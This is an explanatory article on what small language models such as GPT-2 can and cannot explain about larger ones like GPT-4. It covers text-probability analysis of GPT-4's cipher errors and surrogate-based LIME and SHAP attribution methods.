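# Using GPT-2 to study GPT-4: what a smaller language model can and cannot explain about a larger one

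## What it means for a smaller model to explain a larger one

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Researchers who want to know why such a model gave a certain answer often cannot examine it, because the company that owns it keeps its inner workings secret, every query costs money, or the model is too big to take apart. So they examine a smaller model and apply the findings to the larger one. The model whose behaviour they want to explain is the target model, and the smaller one is the stand-in. People use stand-ins for different purposes, such as predicting which texts the target model will get wrong or mapping what goes on inside it, and these purposes do not all require the same evidence.

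### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI made GPT-2 and GPT-4, the two models in the main example. It released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI staggered the releases through 2019 because it worried about malicious uses. The three smaller versions came out in February, May and August, and the largest on November 5, the date of ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The layer counts and widths below come from the encyclopedia article *GPT-2*, which lists slightly lower parameter counts (117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million) for the same four models.

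| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| May | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| August | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 |

GPT-2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, inspect and change its parameters. OpenAI published the largest version's weights to help people detect text that GPT-2 had written. Researchers later began using it to study newer models.

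OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the same general design as GPT-2. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide the changes. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. GPT-3, which came between the two models, gives some idea of the scale. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2.

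GPT-4 is also far more capable than GPT-2. In one sample, the smallest GPT-2 continued the opening "Hello, I'm a language model," with "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts." GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

By late 2026, GPT-2 is much easier to obtain than GPT-4. Anyone can still download its smallest version from the *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which recorded 10,125,941 downloads for one month in mid-2026. GPT-4 is almost unavailable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of March 26, 2026, for the snapshot gpt-4-0314 and October 23, 2026, for gpt-4-0613. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched off old GPT-4 versions in its API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests, on the October date. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point after which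 a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

"GPT-4" refers to several snapshots, so a finding about it should name the snapshot studied. Most researchers can now check a smaller stand-in only against answers recorded while GPT-4 was still running.

### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process at most 1,024 at once. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To train the model, a program runs it on real text and slightly adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came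 next.

The same machinery gives a probability for a whole text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Since the product of many small numbers becomes unmanageably small, researchers add logarithms:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each term is a log-probability, which is further below zero the less likely the model rates the token. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6. When a question has two possible answers, the log-odds is the difference between their log-probabilities. It is zero when the model gives both answers the same probability, and moves further from zero as one becomes more probable than the other.

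Inside the smallest GPT-2, each token starts as a list of 768 numbers. The list passes through 12 layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a word at the start of a sentence can affect the model's prediction at the end only through them. Neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, applies a fixed function to it and outputs a single number. The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, or 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

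A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every text, unlike the parameters, which stay the same. A researcher running GPT-2 on a laptop can record any activation, overwrite it and see what happens to the prediction. GPT-4 is a Transformer, so it presumably has layers, heads and neurons as well, but OpenAI has not published how many or how they are arranged.

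### Why researchers work through a small model

The most obvious reason to study a smaller model in place of a larger one is access. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the APIs of most widely used language models provide at most the log-probabilities of output tokens, while research on a model's internals requires access to all of them. Since October, most people have not been able to get even GPT-4's output.

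Cost also matters, because explaining a model's answer can take many queries. Finding which words of a 1,000-word document led to an answer by deleting one word at a time takes 1,001 queries, one for the full document and one for each deletion. Testing every pair of words takes another 499,500. *Focus-LIME* (2026), a method for explaining how large models handle long documents, uses a proxy model partly with the aim of making explanations more faithful without adding computation. The difference in cost is even larger for experiments that involve training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which rules out retraining it to test a single change.

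The remaining reason to use a smaller model is that it is easier to study. OpenAI observed in 2023 that neurons are hard to inspect by hand in networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A small model has fewer parts to inspect, and its reasoning "might be more transparent", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* Having fewer parts makes it feasible to examine all of them, but each one can still be hard to understand.

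These reasons do not all favour the same stand-in. Someone who lacks access to GPT-4 needs an open model, which could be very large. Someone short of money needs a cheap model, and someone who wants to trace a computation from start to finish needs one with few parts. GPT-2 meets all three needs, but it is quite different from GPT-4. A larger, newer open model would probably resemble GPT-4 more, but it would be harder to analyse.

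Researchers can run a small, interpretable model and a huge one on the same texts, find cases where both make the same inference, and study how the small model makes it. The mechanism they find becomes a hypothesis about the huge model. This is reasonable because both models learned to predict text and may have arrived at the same internal patterns. But the huge model might produce the same words another way, for instance by working out the real-world process behind the text. Given the record of a chess game, both models might name the same common next move, the small one because it has seen that opening many times and the large one because it has kept track of the board.

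Selecting only the cases where GPT-2 and GPT-4 agree leaves mostly easy texts. Almost any method gives the right continuation on an easy text, so agreement there is weak evidence that the two models share a method. The selection also excludes the cases where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-2 fails, which include most of what made people curious about GPT-4.

Small-model research can also be defended without any claim about a particular large model. Biologists worked out the rules of heredity on peas because they could cross and count them. Researchers can likewise learn how to trace networks by working on one small enough to trace completely, then check which of their findings hold in larger ones. This defence seems right to me, but it leaves open what researchers can learn about GPT-4 from GPT-2.

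Two well-known OpenAI projects paired the same models for other purposes. In the 2023 work on neurons, GPT-4 described what GPT-2's neurons respond to, so the larger model was explaining the smaller one. In the work on "weak-to-strong generalization", researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at GPT-2's level. This is a way to train the stronger model, and it does not explain how that model reaches its answers.

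### Four claims that "explains" can stand for

If GPT-2 and GPT-4 both give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinets", the claim that GPT-2 explains GPT-4's choice could mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is that GPT-2's answer predicts GPT-4's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.06, while GPT-4 gives them 0.60 and 0.02. The log-odds of "are" over "is" are then about 1.6 for GPT-2 and 3.4 for GPT-4, so both models favor "are", but GPT-4 does so more strongly. Prediction fidelity is the degree to which a stand-in's answers and confidence track the target model's over many sentences. Measuring it requires only the target model's outputs, so old records of GPT-4's answers can be enough. But GPT-2 could predict GPT-4's choice of verb very well even if the two models arrived at it in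 unrelated ways.

A claim about inputs goes further and identifies the words that mattered. Two models can give the same answer while relying on different words. In the sentence about the keys, a model that follows English grammar matches the verb to "keys" and answers "are", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun also answers "are", because "cabinets" is plural too. Changing "keys" to "key" separates the two rules, since the first model should switch to "is" and the second should stay with "are". An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an answer. Researchers often compute it by ablation, which means removing or disabling something to see what changes. Attribution fidelity is the degree to which the stand-in's scores track the target model's. Checking it requires running the target model on altered sentences, which a file of its old answers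 will rarely include.

A claim about mechanism describes the computation between input and output. In GPT-2, a researcher can look for attention heads that carry the information "plural" from "keys" to the end of the sentence, switch them off and see whether the log-odds for "are" fall. A set of connected components that together carry out a task is called a circuit. Nobody can run this experiment on GPT-4 without its weights. The finding also can't carry over part by part, because a particular head in GPT-2's fifth layer has no obvious counterpart in a network whose architecture is unknown. A more abstract description might carry over, such as "some component copies the subject's number to the place where the verb will go".

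If two models carry out the same computation on a set of sentences, they will give the same answers and depend on the same words. But models that match in both ways can still compute their answers differently. For example, both can depend on "keys" while one fetches the information in a single step and the other passes it along through several layers. Chlenski and colleagues therefore test stand-ins separately at the levels of prediction, attribution and mechanism.

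Their scheme leaves out the claim about training, which would explain why the model came to behave this way. For "are", the natural answer is that the training text contained many plural subjects followed by plural verbs, and that training rewarded the model for predicting them. To test that answer properly, a researcher would remove or alter such sentences and train the model again. This is affordable with a model of GPT-2's size, but GPT-2's own training cannot be reproduced exactly. Although the weights are public, Hugging Face notes that OpenAI never released WebText, the 40 gigabytes of web pages on which it trained the model, and did not disclose the exact details of the training. A researcher has to substitute another collection of text and hope that the difference does not matter.

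GPT-4's second round of training, on human feedback, makes its behaviour even harder to explain using GPT-2. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this round and found that both versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* concluded that the model's exam ability seems to come mainly from the earlier training on text. This is good evidence about where the ability came from, and OpenAI could get it because it had both versions of GPT-4. The original GPT-2 had no second round, so if GPT-4 declines a request because of what people rewarded during the feedback stage, GPT-2's training offers nothing to compare.

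## Using GPT-2's text probabilities to explain GPT-4's errors

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2 to help explain why GPT-4 fails at some simple puzzles. The researchers used GPT-2 to measure how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text, not to attempt the puzzles. They checked whether GPT-4 made more mistakes when that probability was low.

GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both trained by autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues argued that this training leaves traces, which they call "embers", in everything the model does later. In particular, a language model should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on a task where probability shouldn't matter. Decoding a cipher is such a task, because each message has exactly one correct decoding. In 2023, they tested GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 snapshot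 gpt-4-0613 on eleven tasks. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the accuracies below don't reflect what current models can do.

### How GPT-2 scores a sentence

GPT-2 scores a sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. One sentence in the study is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" In this example, which uses invented numbers, the log-probabilities of the tokens up to "their" add up to −35.0. If GPT-2 gives "own" a probability of 0.4 and the question mark 0.5, their log-probabilities are −0.9 and −0.7, and the sentence scores −36.6. If "owl" replaces "own" and has a probability of 0.00004, its log-probability is −10.1, and the sentence scores −45.8, assuming the question mark's probability stays the same. The gap of 9.2 means that GPT-2 assigns the first sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the second.

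When a word has several tokens, the program adds up their log-probabilities. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2025) uses GPT-2 this way to colour each word of an official letter by how unexpected it is. Every extra token lowers the total, so sentences can be compared fairly only if they are about the same length.

GPT-2 can score any text. GPT-4's own log-probabilities would have been a more direct measure, but an interface that returns them only for the model's own output can't be used to score a sentence someone else wrote.

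### Why a common wrong answer can beat a rare right one

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13 uses a shift of 13, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". It appears in web text because people post puzzle hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads them by accident.

McCoy and colleagues describe decoding as a search for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output for which the following product is largest:

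P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, is how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext. The second, the prior, is how probable the candidate is without the ciphertext. If a model had mastered rot-13, the likelihood would be zero for every candidate except the correct one, and the prior would make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also assigns some likelihood to nearly correct candidates, so the prior can determine which one it outputs.

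The table applies this to the bridge sentence, using only invented numbers. The prior for "own" is 10,000 times the prior for "owl", as in the scores above. The imperfect decoder gives a likelihood of 0.9 to the correct word and 0.001 to a word that is one letter off.

| Last word of the ciphertext | Candidate | Likelihood | Prior (relative) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bjy | owl (correct) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
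| bjy | own | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |
| bja | own (correct) | 0.9 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| bja | owl | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Given "bjy", the decoder rates the wrong answer, "own", about eleven times as probable as "owl", although "owl" fits the ciphertext 900 times better. Given "bja", it favors the correct answer, "own", by an enormous margin, so on ordinary sentences it would appear to have mastered the cipher. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. At that setting, a model that favors "own" by eleven to one outputs "own" every time.

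If further training lowered the likelihood of the near miss from 0.001 to 0.00001, the product for "own" would drop to 0.1, and "owl" would have the higher product. If the argument is right, the bias toward common answers should be strongest when a model is unsure how to do the task, and should fade as the model improves.

McCoy and colleagues offer the formula, which multiplies a likelihood by a prior, as a description of the problem a language model has to solve. They say they don't claim that GPT-4 does this multiplication, and their argument doesn't require it to. The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), makes the same argument, which predicts that some answers are harder than others for a language model but not that any are impossible.

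### The sentences and the scores

To test the prediction, the researchers needed answers that differed in probability but were otherwise as similar as possible. They began with articles that the news site Global Voices published in the first half of June 2023. For the high-probability set, they used GPT-2 to find the least predictable token in each sentence and kept 100 sentences in which even that token was fairly predictable.

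For the medium-probability set, they had RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, replace words with less likely ones of the same length. They picked versions that were still grammatical. For the low-probability set they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. The bridge sentence went through these stages:

- High: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
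- Medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-2 then scored the answers and the inputs. In the rot-13 task, the average log-probability of the answers fell from −58.4 in the high set to −86.3 in the medium set and −144.5 in the low set. At about 20 tokens a sentence, this is roughly a one-in-19 chance per token in the high set and one in 1,500 in the low set. These per-token figures are approximate because the token counts come from GPT-4's tokenizer. The input ciphertexts are gibberish in every set, and their average log-probabilities stayed between −302.6 and −306.9. Average sentence length was also the same in all the sets, so longer or stranger inputs are very unlikely to explain any drop in GPT-4's performance on the low set.

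GPT-4 did a lot worse. The table gives its accuracy on decoding rot-13, on putting a reversed list of words back in order, and on translating from Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "frogs" into "ogsfray".

| Task | GPT-2's average score for the answer, high set | Same, low set | GPT-4's accuracy, high set | Same, low set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 decoding | −58.4 | −144.5 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
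| Word reversal | −58.4 | −144.5 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Pig Latin decoding | −62.5 | −132.3 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

Each accuracy was measured on 100 sentences, so chance could change it by several percentage points but not by forty. For rot-13 and reversal, a single wrong letter made the whole answer wrong.

Rot-13 and reversal used the same sentences, so GPT-2's scores for the answers are identical, but GPT-4's accuracy differed between the two tasks. It reversed scrambled sentences about as accurately (0.53) as it decoded ordinary ones from rot-13 (0.51). GPT-2's scores therefore help predict which sentences within a task GPT-4 is more likely to get wrong, but not how hard the task itself is. In the Bayesian account, GPT-4's likelihoods are sharper for reversal than for rot-13, and GPT-2's scores don't measure those likelihoods.

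The effect was much smaller when GPT-4 had to join the first letters of seven words into a seven-letter word. The researchers ranked the possible answers by having GPT-2 score each word inside the frame *The word is "…"* and subtracting the score of the frame's opening. GPT-4 got 76% right when the answer was a common word such as "STOPPED" and 67% when it was a rare one such as "GAMELIN". The weaker GPT-3.5 had a larger drop, from 39% to 18%, as expected from the argument.

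### Predicting the wrong word

Many theories predict that odd sentences are harder, so a fall in accuracy is a fairly weak test of the Bayesian argument. The argument also predicts what GPT-4 will write when it makes a mistake. To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word by hand in each high-probability sentence. The new word had to be grammatical but unlikely in context, and within two letter edits of the original. They encoded the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-4 to decode them.

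GPT-4 wrote the original, likelier word more often than the correct one, and so did GPT-3.5. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others", and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". I think this is the best evidence in the study, because a model that was merely bad at unusual sentences could have made many different mistakes, and the researchers had predicted which one was likely.

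GPT-2 contributed little to this part, since people chose the substitute words and judged them unlikely. It could have made the prediction by scoring both versions of each sentence and picking the more probable one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that human decoders would make the same mistake and write "own", though they did not test any.

GPT-4's errors on rarer ciphers are more extreme, and they also fit the argument. With a shift of 10, its answers were on average 68 letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Some of its answers were famous sentences. When the correct text described a doctor of humanities who founded a university, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When a model can extract almost nothing from the ciphertext, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior, which is high for well-known quotations.

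GPT-2's text probabilities don't explain some of GPT-4's other errors. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered" where the correct answer began "This decision was influenced". McCoy and colleagues point out that "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so GPT-2's score for the sentence alone would have predicted the opposite mistake, with "decision" replacing "decryption". They attribute the error to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely.

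### Separating the answer from the input

The study also used GPT-2's scores in a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the chance of a correct answer while the others stay fixed. The rot-13 regression had five factors: GPT-2's log-probabilities for the input and the output, the number of tokens in each, and the number of characters. The output's log-probability had a clear effect on GPT-4's decoding (p < 10⁻⁷, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than once in ten million tries). The effects for reversal and Pig Latin were even stronger.

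This works only if the factors vary separately, and in a task called article swapping they did not. GPT-4 received sentences in which each "a", "an" or "the" had changed places with the word after it, as in "even for moment a", and had to restore the order. Its accuracy fell from 0.83 on the high-probability set to 0.02 on the low-probability set. But the input and output contain the same words in almost the same order, so an improbable output nearly always came with an improbable input. The variance inflation factor, the usual measure of this collinearity, was above 10, and the researchers had set 5 as their limit. They dropped the input score and found a strong effect of the output score, but they could not determine from that regression whether the input or the output was responsible.

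They tried to find out by running the task in both directions with two kinds of misplaced article. Here are GPT-4's accuracies, all for sentences from the high-probability set:

| Disordered form | Restoring the normal sentence | Producing the disordered one |
|---|---|---|
| "even for moment a" | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| "even a for moment" | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Each row uses the same two texts as input and output, and GPT-4 does better when it has to write the normal one. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the output matters more. The evidence is weaker than for rot-13, because the disordered form also matters a lot and the instruction changes with the direction (swap with the next word, or with the previous one).

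Rot-13 allows a cleaner version of the same comparison. Shifting a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. The difference is in the output, which is English when decoding and gibberish when encoding. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them correctly.

The input's probability had some effect of its own on GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly and 11% of scrambled ones. In reversal, Pig Latin and the first-letter task, the input's probability had no reliable effect.

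### What GPT-2 cannot supply: how common a task is

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that GPT-4 would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-2's scores couldn't measure how common a task is, so the researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for names such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher". They checked the results by hand to remove false matches, such as a gene called ROT2. By their count, web text mentions rot-13 about 60 times as often as rot-2, the cipher with a shift of 2.

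GPT-4 decoded about half of the high-probability sentences in rot-13 and 2% of them in rot-2. Both ciphers encoded the same 100 sentences, with the same GPT-2 scores, so the probability of the answer cannot explain the difference. A shift of 2 is also no harder to compute than a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, both of which are common in C4, but less than 3% with any other shift except 13. The regression that compared rot-13 with rot-2 used GPT-2's scores only as controls, to check that neither cipher had less probable inputs or outputs than the other.

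GPT-4 sorted lists in alphabetical order with an accuracy of 0.80, but its accuracy in reverse alphabetical order was 0.32. The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order". For lists of numbers, "descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", and the accuracies were 0.80 and 0.82, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

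The counts are also imperfect because they come from C4, a substitute for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, and because a mention of a cipher isn't necessarily a worked example of it. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents, with more textbook-style explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. They may be right, but outsiders can't check this without access to the data.

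### What GPT-2's score measures

GPT-2's score reflects how probable a text is under a model trained on web pages that people had linked to by the end of 2017, not how probable it is under GPT-4. Both models probably assign a scrambled sentence a lower probability than a normal one, and the study's sets are so far apart that almost any language model would put them in the same order. The choice of model could matter for finer comparisons. For example, a phrase that became common in 2020 would have a low probability under GPT-2 but not under GPT-4. OpenAI's later training on human feedback may also have changed which answers GPT-4 tends to give, and McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis.

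GPT-2's probability score doesn't measure how hard a text is for people. Černý and colleagues hoped to use it to find difficult passages in official documents, but they found that GPT-2 rates stock legal phrases as highly predictable, although ordinary readers struggle with them. They attribute the high ratings to the amount of legal text on the web.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether it expresses that message grammatically. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In the cipher study, the step from the high set to the medium set changes the message but keeps the grammar. The step from medium to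 low destroys the grammar and accounts for about two thirds of the drop in GPT-2's score. Comparing only the high and low sets therefore doesn't show how much of GPT-4's trouble comes from unlikely messages and how much from bad grammar. The one-word edits also help separate the two, since "a bridge of their owl" is unlikely but still grammatical.

The study claims that GPT-4 makes these errors because it learned by predicting text. The experiments establish that GPT-4's accuracy depends on the probability of the answer. They cannot establish that next-word training is the cause, since nobody trained a second GPT-4 in some other way to compare. The argument for that cause is still a good one, mainly because it was made first and the errors then turned out as predicted. GPT-2 was used only to measure text probabilities, and another language model could have replaced it. The study does not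 measure prediction fidelity, because GPT-2 gave no answers to compare with GPT-4's. It also does not identify which parts of a prompt GPT-4 relied on, or any circuit inside it.

### OpenAI's o1 and later models

McCoy and colleagues tried prompts that gave GPT-4 a chance to work the answer out, telling it to decode one letter at a time and write down each step. Its decoding accuracy rose considerably, but it still did better on probable sentences than on improbable ones.

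In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated a selection of the earlier tasks on it, leaving out the largest because each query was expensive. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy still rose with the probability of the answer, from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on the most probable. The effect was in the same direction on the other tasks that varied the answer's probability (reversal, Pig Latin and article swapping).

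OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took, and this count served as a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

The effect of task frequency had shrunk much further. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than a shift of 12, but only when the answers had medium or low probability. In the acronym task, it scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, but used far more tokens on the second letters. In sorting, Pig Latin and arithmetic, it used almost the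 same number of tokens for common and rare versions.

These results fit the Bayesian argument, in which a better decoder relies less on the prior. They do not show where in o1's processing the remaining effect arises. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it could come from generating each reasoning step, or from a preference for lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

It is still unclear whether the effect persists in the models of 2025 and 2026. A high score on these old puzzles would not settle the question, because o1 could reach nearly 100% and still use more tokens on the rare version. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by writing a short program for the cipher, which would decode "owl" as reliably as "own". A useful new test would have to turn such tools off and use puzzles hard enough that current models get some wrong.

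## Explaining a large model's answers by perturbing the input of a small one

The cipher study used GPT-2 only to measure text. A small model can also stand in for the large one by doing the same task, so that researchers can study its answers instead. One way to do this is to perturb the input, repeatedly deleting or changing parts of it and recording how the small model's answer changes. Researchers then infer that the words that affected the small model's answer also mattered to the large model.

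### From deletions to attributions

LIME and Kernel SHAP are two widely used methods for turning deletions into attributions. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published Kernel SHAP in 2017. Both methods need a model's outputs but not its weights, so they work on closed models. They share these steps:

1. Split the input into parts, such as words, sentences or the worked examples in a prompt.
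2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its answer, usually as a probability.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer from the parts that are present. It has a starting value and one number for each part, and it adds up the numbers for the parts that a copy still contains.
5. Use the number for each part as that part's attribution.

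The methods differ in how much each copy counts in the fit. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, because it is meant to describe how the model behaves near that one input. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies with almost everything or almost nothing deleted. Lundberg and Lee chose its weights so that the fitted numbers are Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the answer from adding that part, over every order in which the parts could be added.

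Suppose a model estimates the probability that "The film was not bad" is positive, and only "not" and "bad" can be deleted. The table gives invented probabilities for the four versions of the sentence and the values Kernel SHAP's linear model predicts for them.

| Version | Model's probability of "positive" | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not bad | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The film was bad | 0.10 | 0.55 |
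| The film was not | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| The film was | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. Adding it after "bad" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, a change of +0.70. The attribution of "not" is the average of these changes, +0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.50 and +0.40, so its attribution is −0.05. The linear model starts at 0.60 and adds the two attributions.

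The linear model gets the full sentence and the bare one exactly right, but it gives "The film was bad" a slightly positive score. It can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", because it only adds up separate numbers. With a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly predicts the model's classification of two of the four versions. Researchers often call this share the explanation's fidelity, but it measures the linear model's accuracy and is different from attribution fidelity.

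### The price of 50,000 queries

A text with two deletable words has only four versions, but one with 20 has more than a million, so researchers run the model on a random sample. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation. The paper gives the example of shortening a long prompt for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a successor to GPT-4. LIME could identify which of the worked examples in the prompt contribute least. But explaining the answers to 50 test questions would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100, which could easily be more than the shorter prompt would save. At the listed price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $100 pays for about 800 tokens per query.

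Liu and colleagues therefore run the altered copies through a small open-weight model and use its attributions to explain the large model's answer. They cite earlier findings that language models tend to behave alike on similar inputs. Since this doesn't hold for every task or input, they test the small model before relying on it, a procedure they call "screen-and-apply".

### Two checks on the stand-in

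The first check covers a whole task, such as judging film reviews. For each input in a sample, the researchers produce one explanation from the stand-in and one from the target model. They score both explanations by how often they predict the target's answers on altered copies of the input, then calculate:

d = (accuracy of the stand-in's explanation) − 0.9 × (accuracy of the target's own explanation)

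If the target's own explanation predicts 80% of the target's answers and the stand-in's predicts 76%, d is 0.76 − 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.04. A positive d means the stand-in's explanation is more than 90% as accurate as the target's own. Comparing the explanations on the same inputs matters because some inputs are hard to explain with either model.

After each new input, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average d. The stand-in passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if it is all below. Otherwise they add another input, up to 50, and the stand-in fails if the interval still includes zero at that point. Checking the interval after every input gives a poor stand-in repeated chances to pass by luck, so the error rate can be higher than a 95% interval suggests.

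The second check applies to each input whose answer the user wants explained. Both models answer the unaltered input, and the user accepts the stand-in's explanation only if the answers match, because an account of why one model answered "positive" can't explain why another answered "negative". If the answers differ, the user falls back on the target model and pays for the full set of queries. The first check likewise samples only inputs on which the two models agree.

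### How agreement limits the saving

Liu and colleagues measure the saving as a ratio:

cost reduction = (cost of explaining everything with the target) / (stand-in's cost + fallback cost + screening cost)

As an invented example, suppose someone wants to explain 1,000 answers. Each explanation costs $2 with the target and 5 cents with the stand-in, and the two models agree on 90% of the inputs. Using the target for everything would cost $2,000. Using the stand-in for the 900 inputs where the models agree would cost $45, using the target for the other 100 would cost $200, and screening on 20 inputs would cost about $40. The total would be about $285, roughly a seventh as much.

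Most of the remaining cost comes from the fallback. Even if the stand-in and the screening were free, the user would still pay $200, so the saving could not exceed 90%. If each input costs about the same to explain, the method can't save a larger share of the cost than the share of inputs on which the models agree. A cheaper stand-in can therefore cost more overall if it often disagrees with the target.

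### Results on twelve models

Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. Five were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and served as stand-ins: four versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The seven targets included GPT-4o, the cheaper GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. GPT-2 was not tested. The smallest Qwen has a third as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, but it is several years newer.

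The three main tasks were judging 2,210 sentences from film reviews, answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions in five high-school subjects, and writing short answers to 200 questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers added three more datasets to see whether the results carried over. The table shows how well LIME explanations from GPT-4o and from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen predicted GPT-4o's answers on altered inputs.

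| Task | GPT-4o's own explanations | Qwen 7B's explanations | Qwen's score as a share of GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
| High-school exams | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Google questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Full film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |
| Fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Web questions | 90.1% | 84.3% | 94% |

The study's headline claim of "over 90% fidelity" is based on these results. It holds for the averages, but not for all five subjects in the exam score. In world history, Qwen's explanations scored 85.2%, which is 88% of the 96.8% that GPT-4o's own explanations scored. Qwen's exam scores also include only the questions on which it agreed with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's include all of them. If the agreed questions are easier to explain, the ratios are slightly too high.

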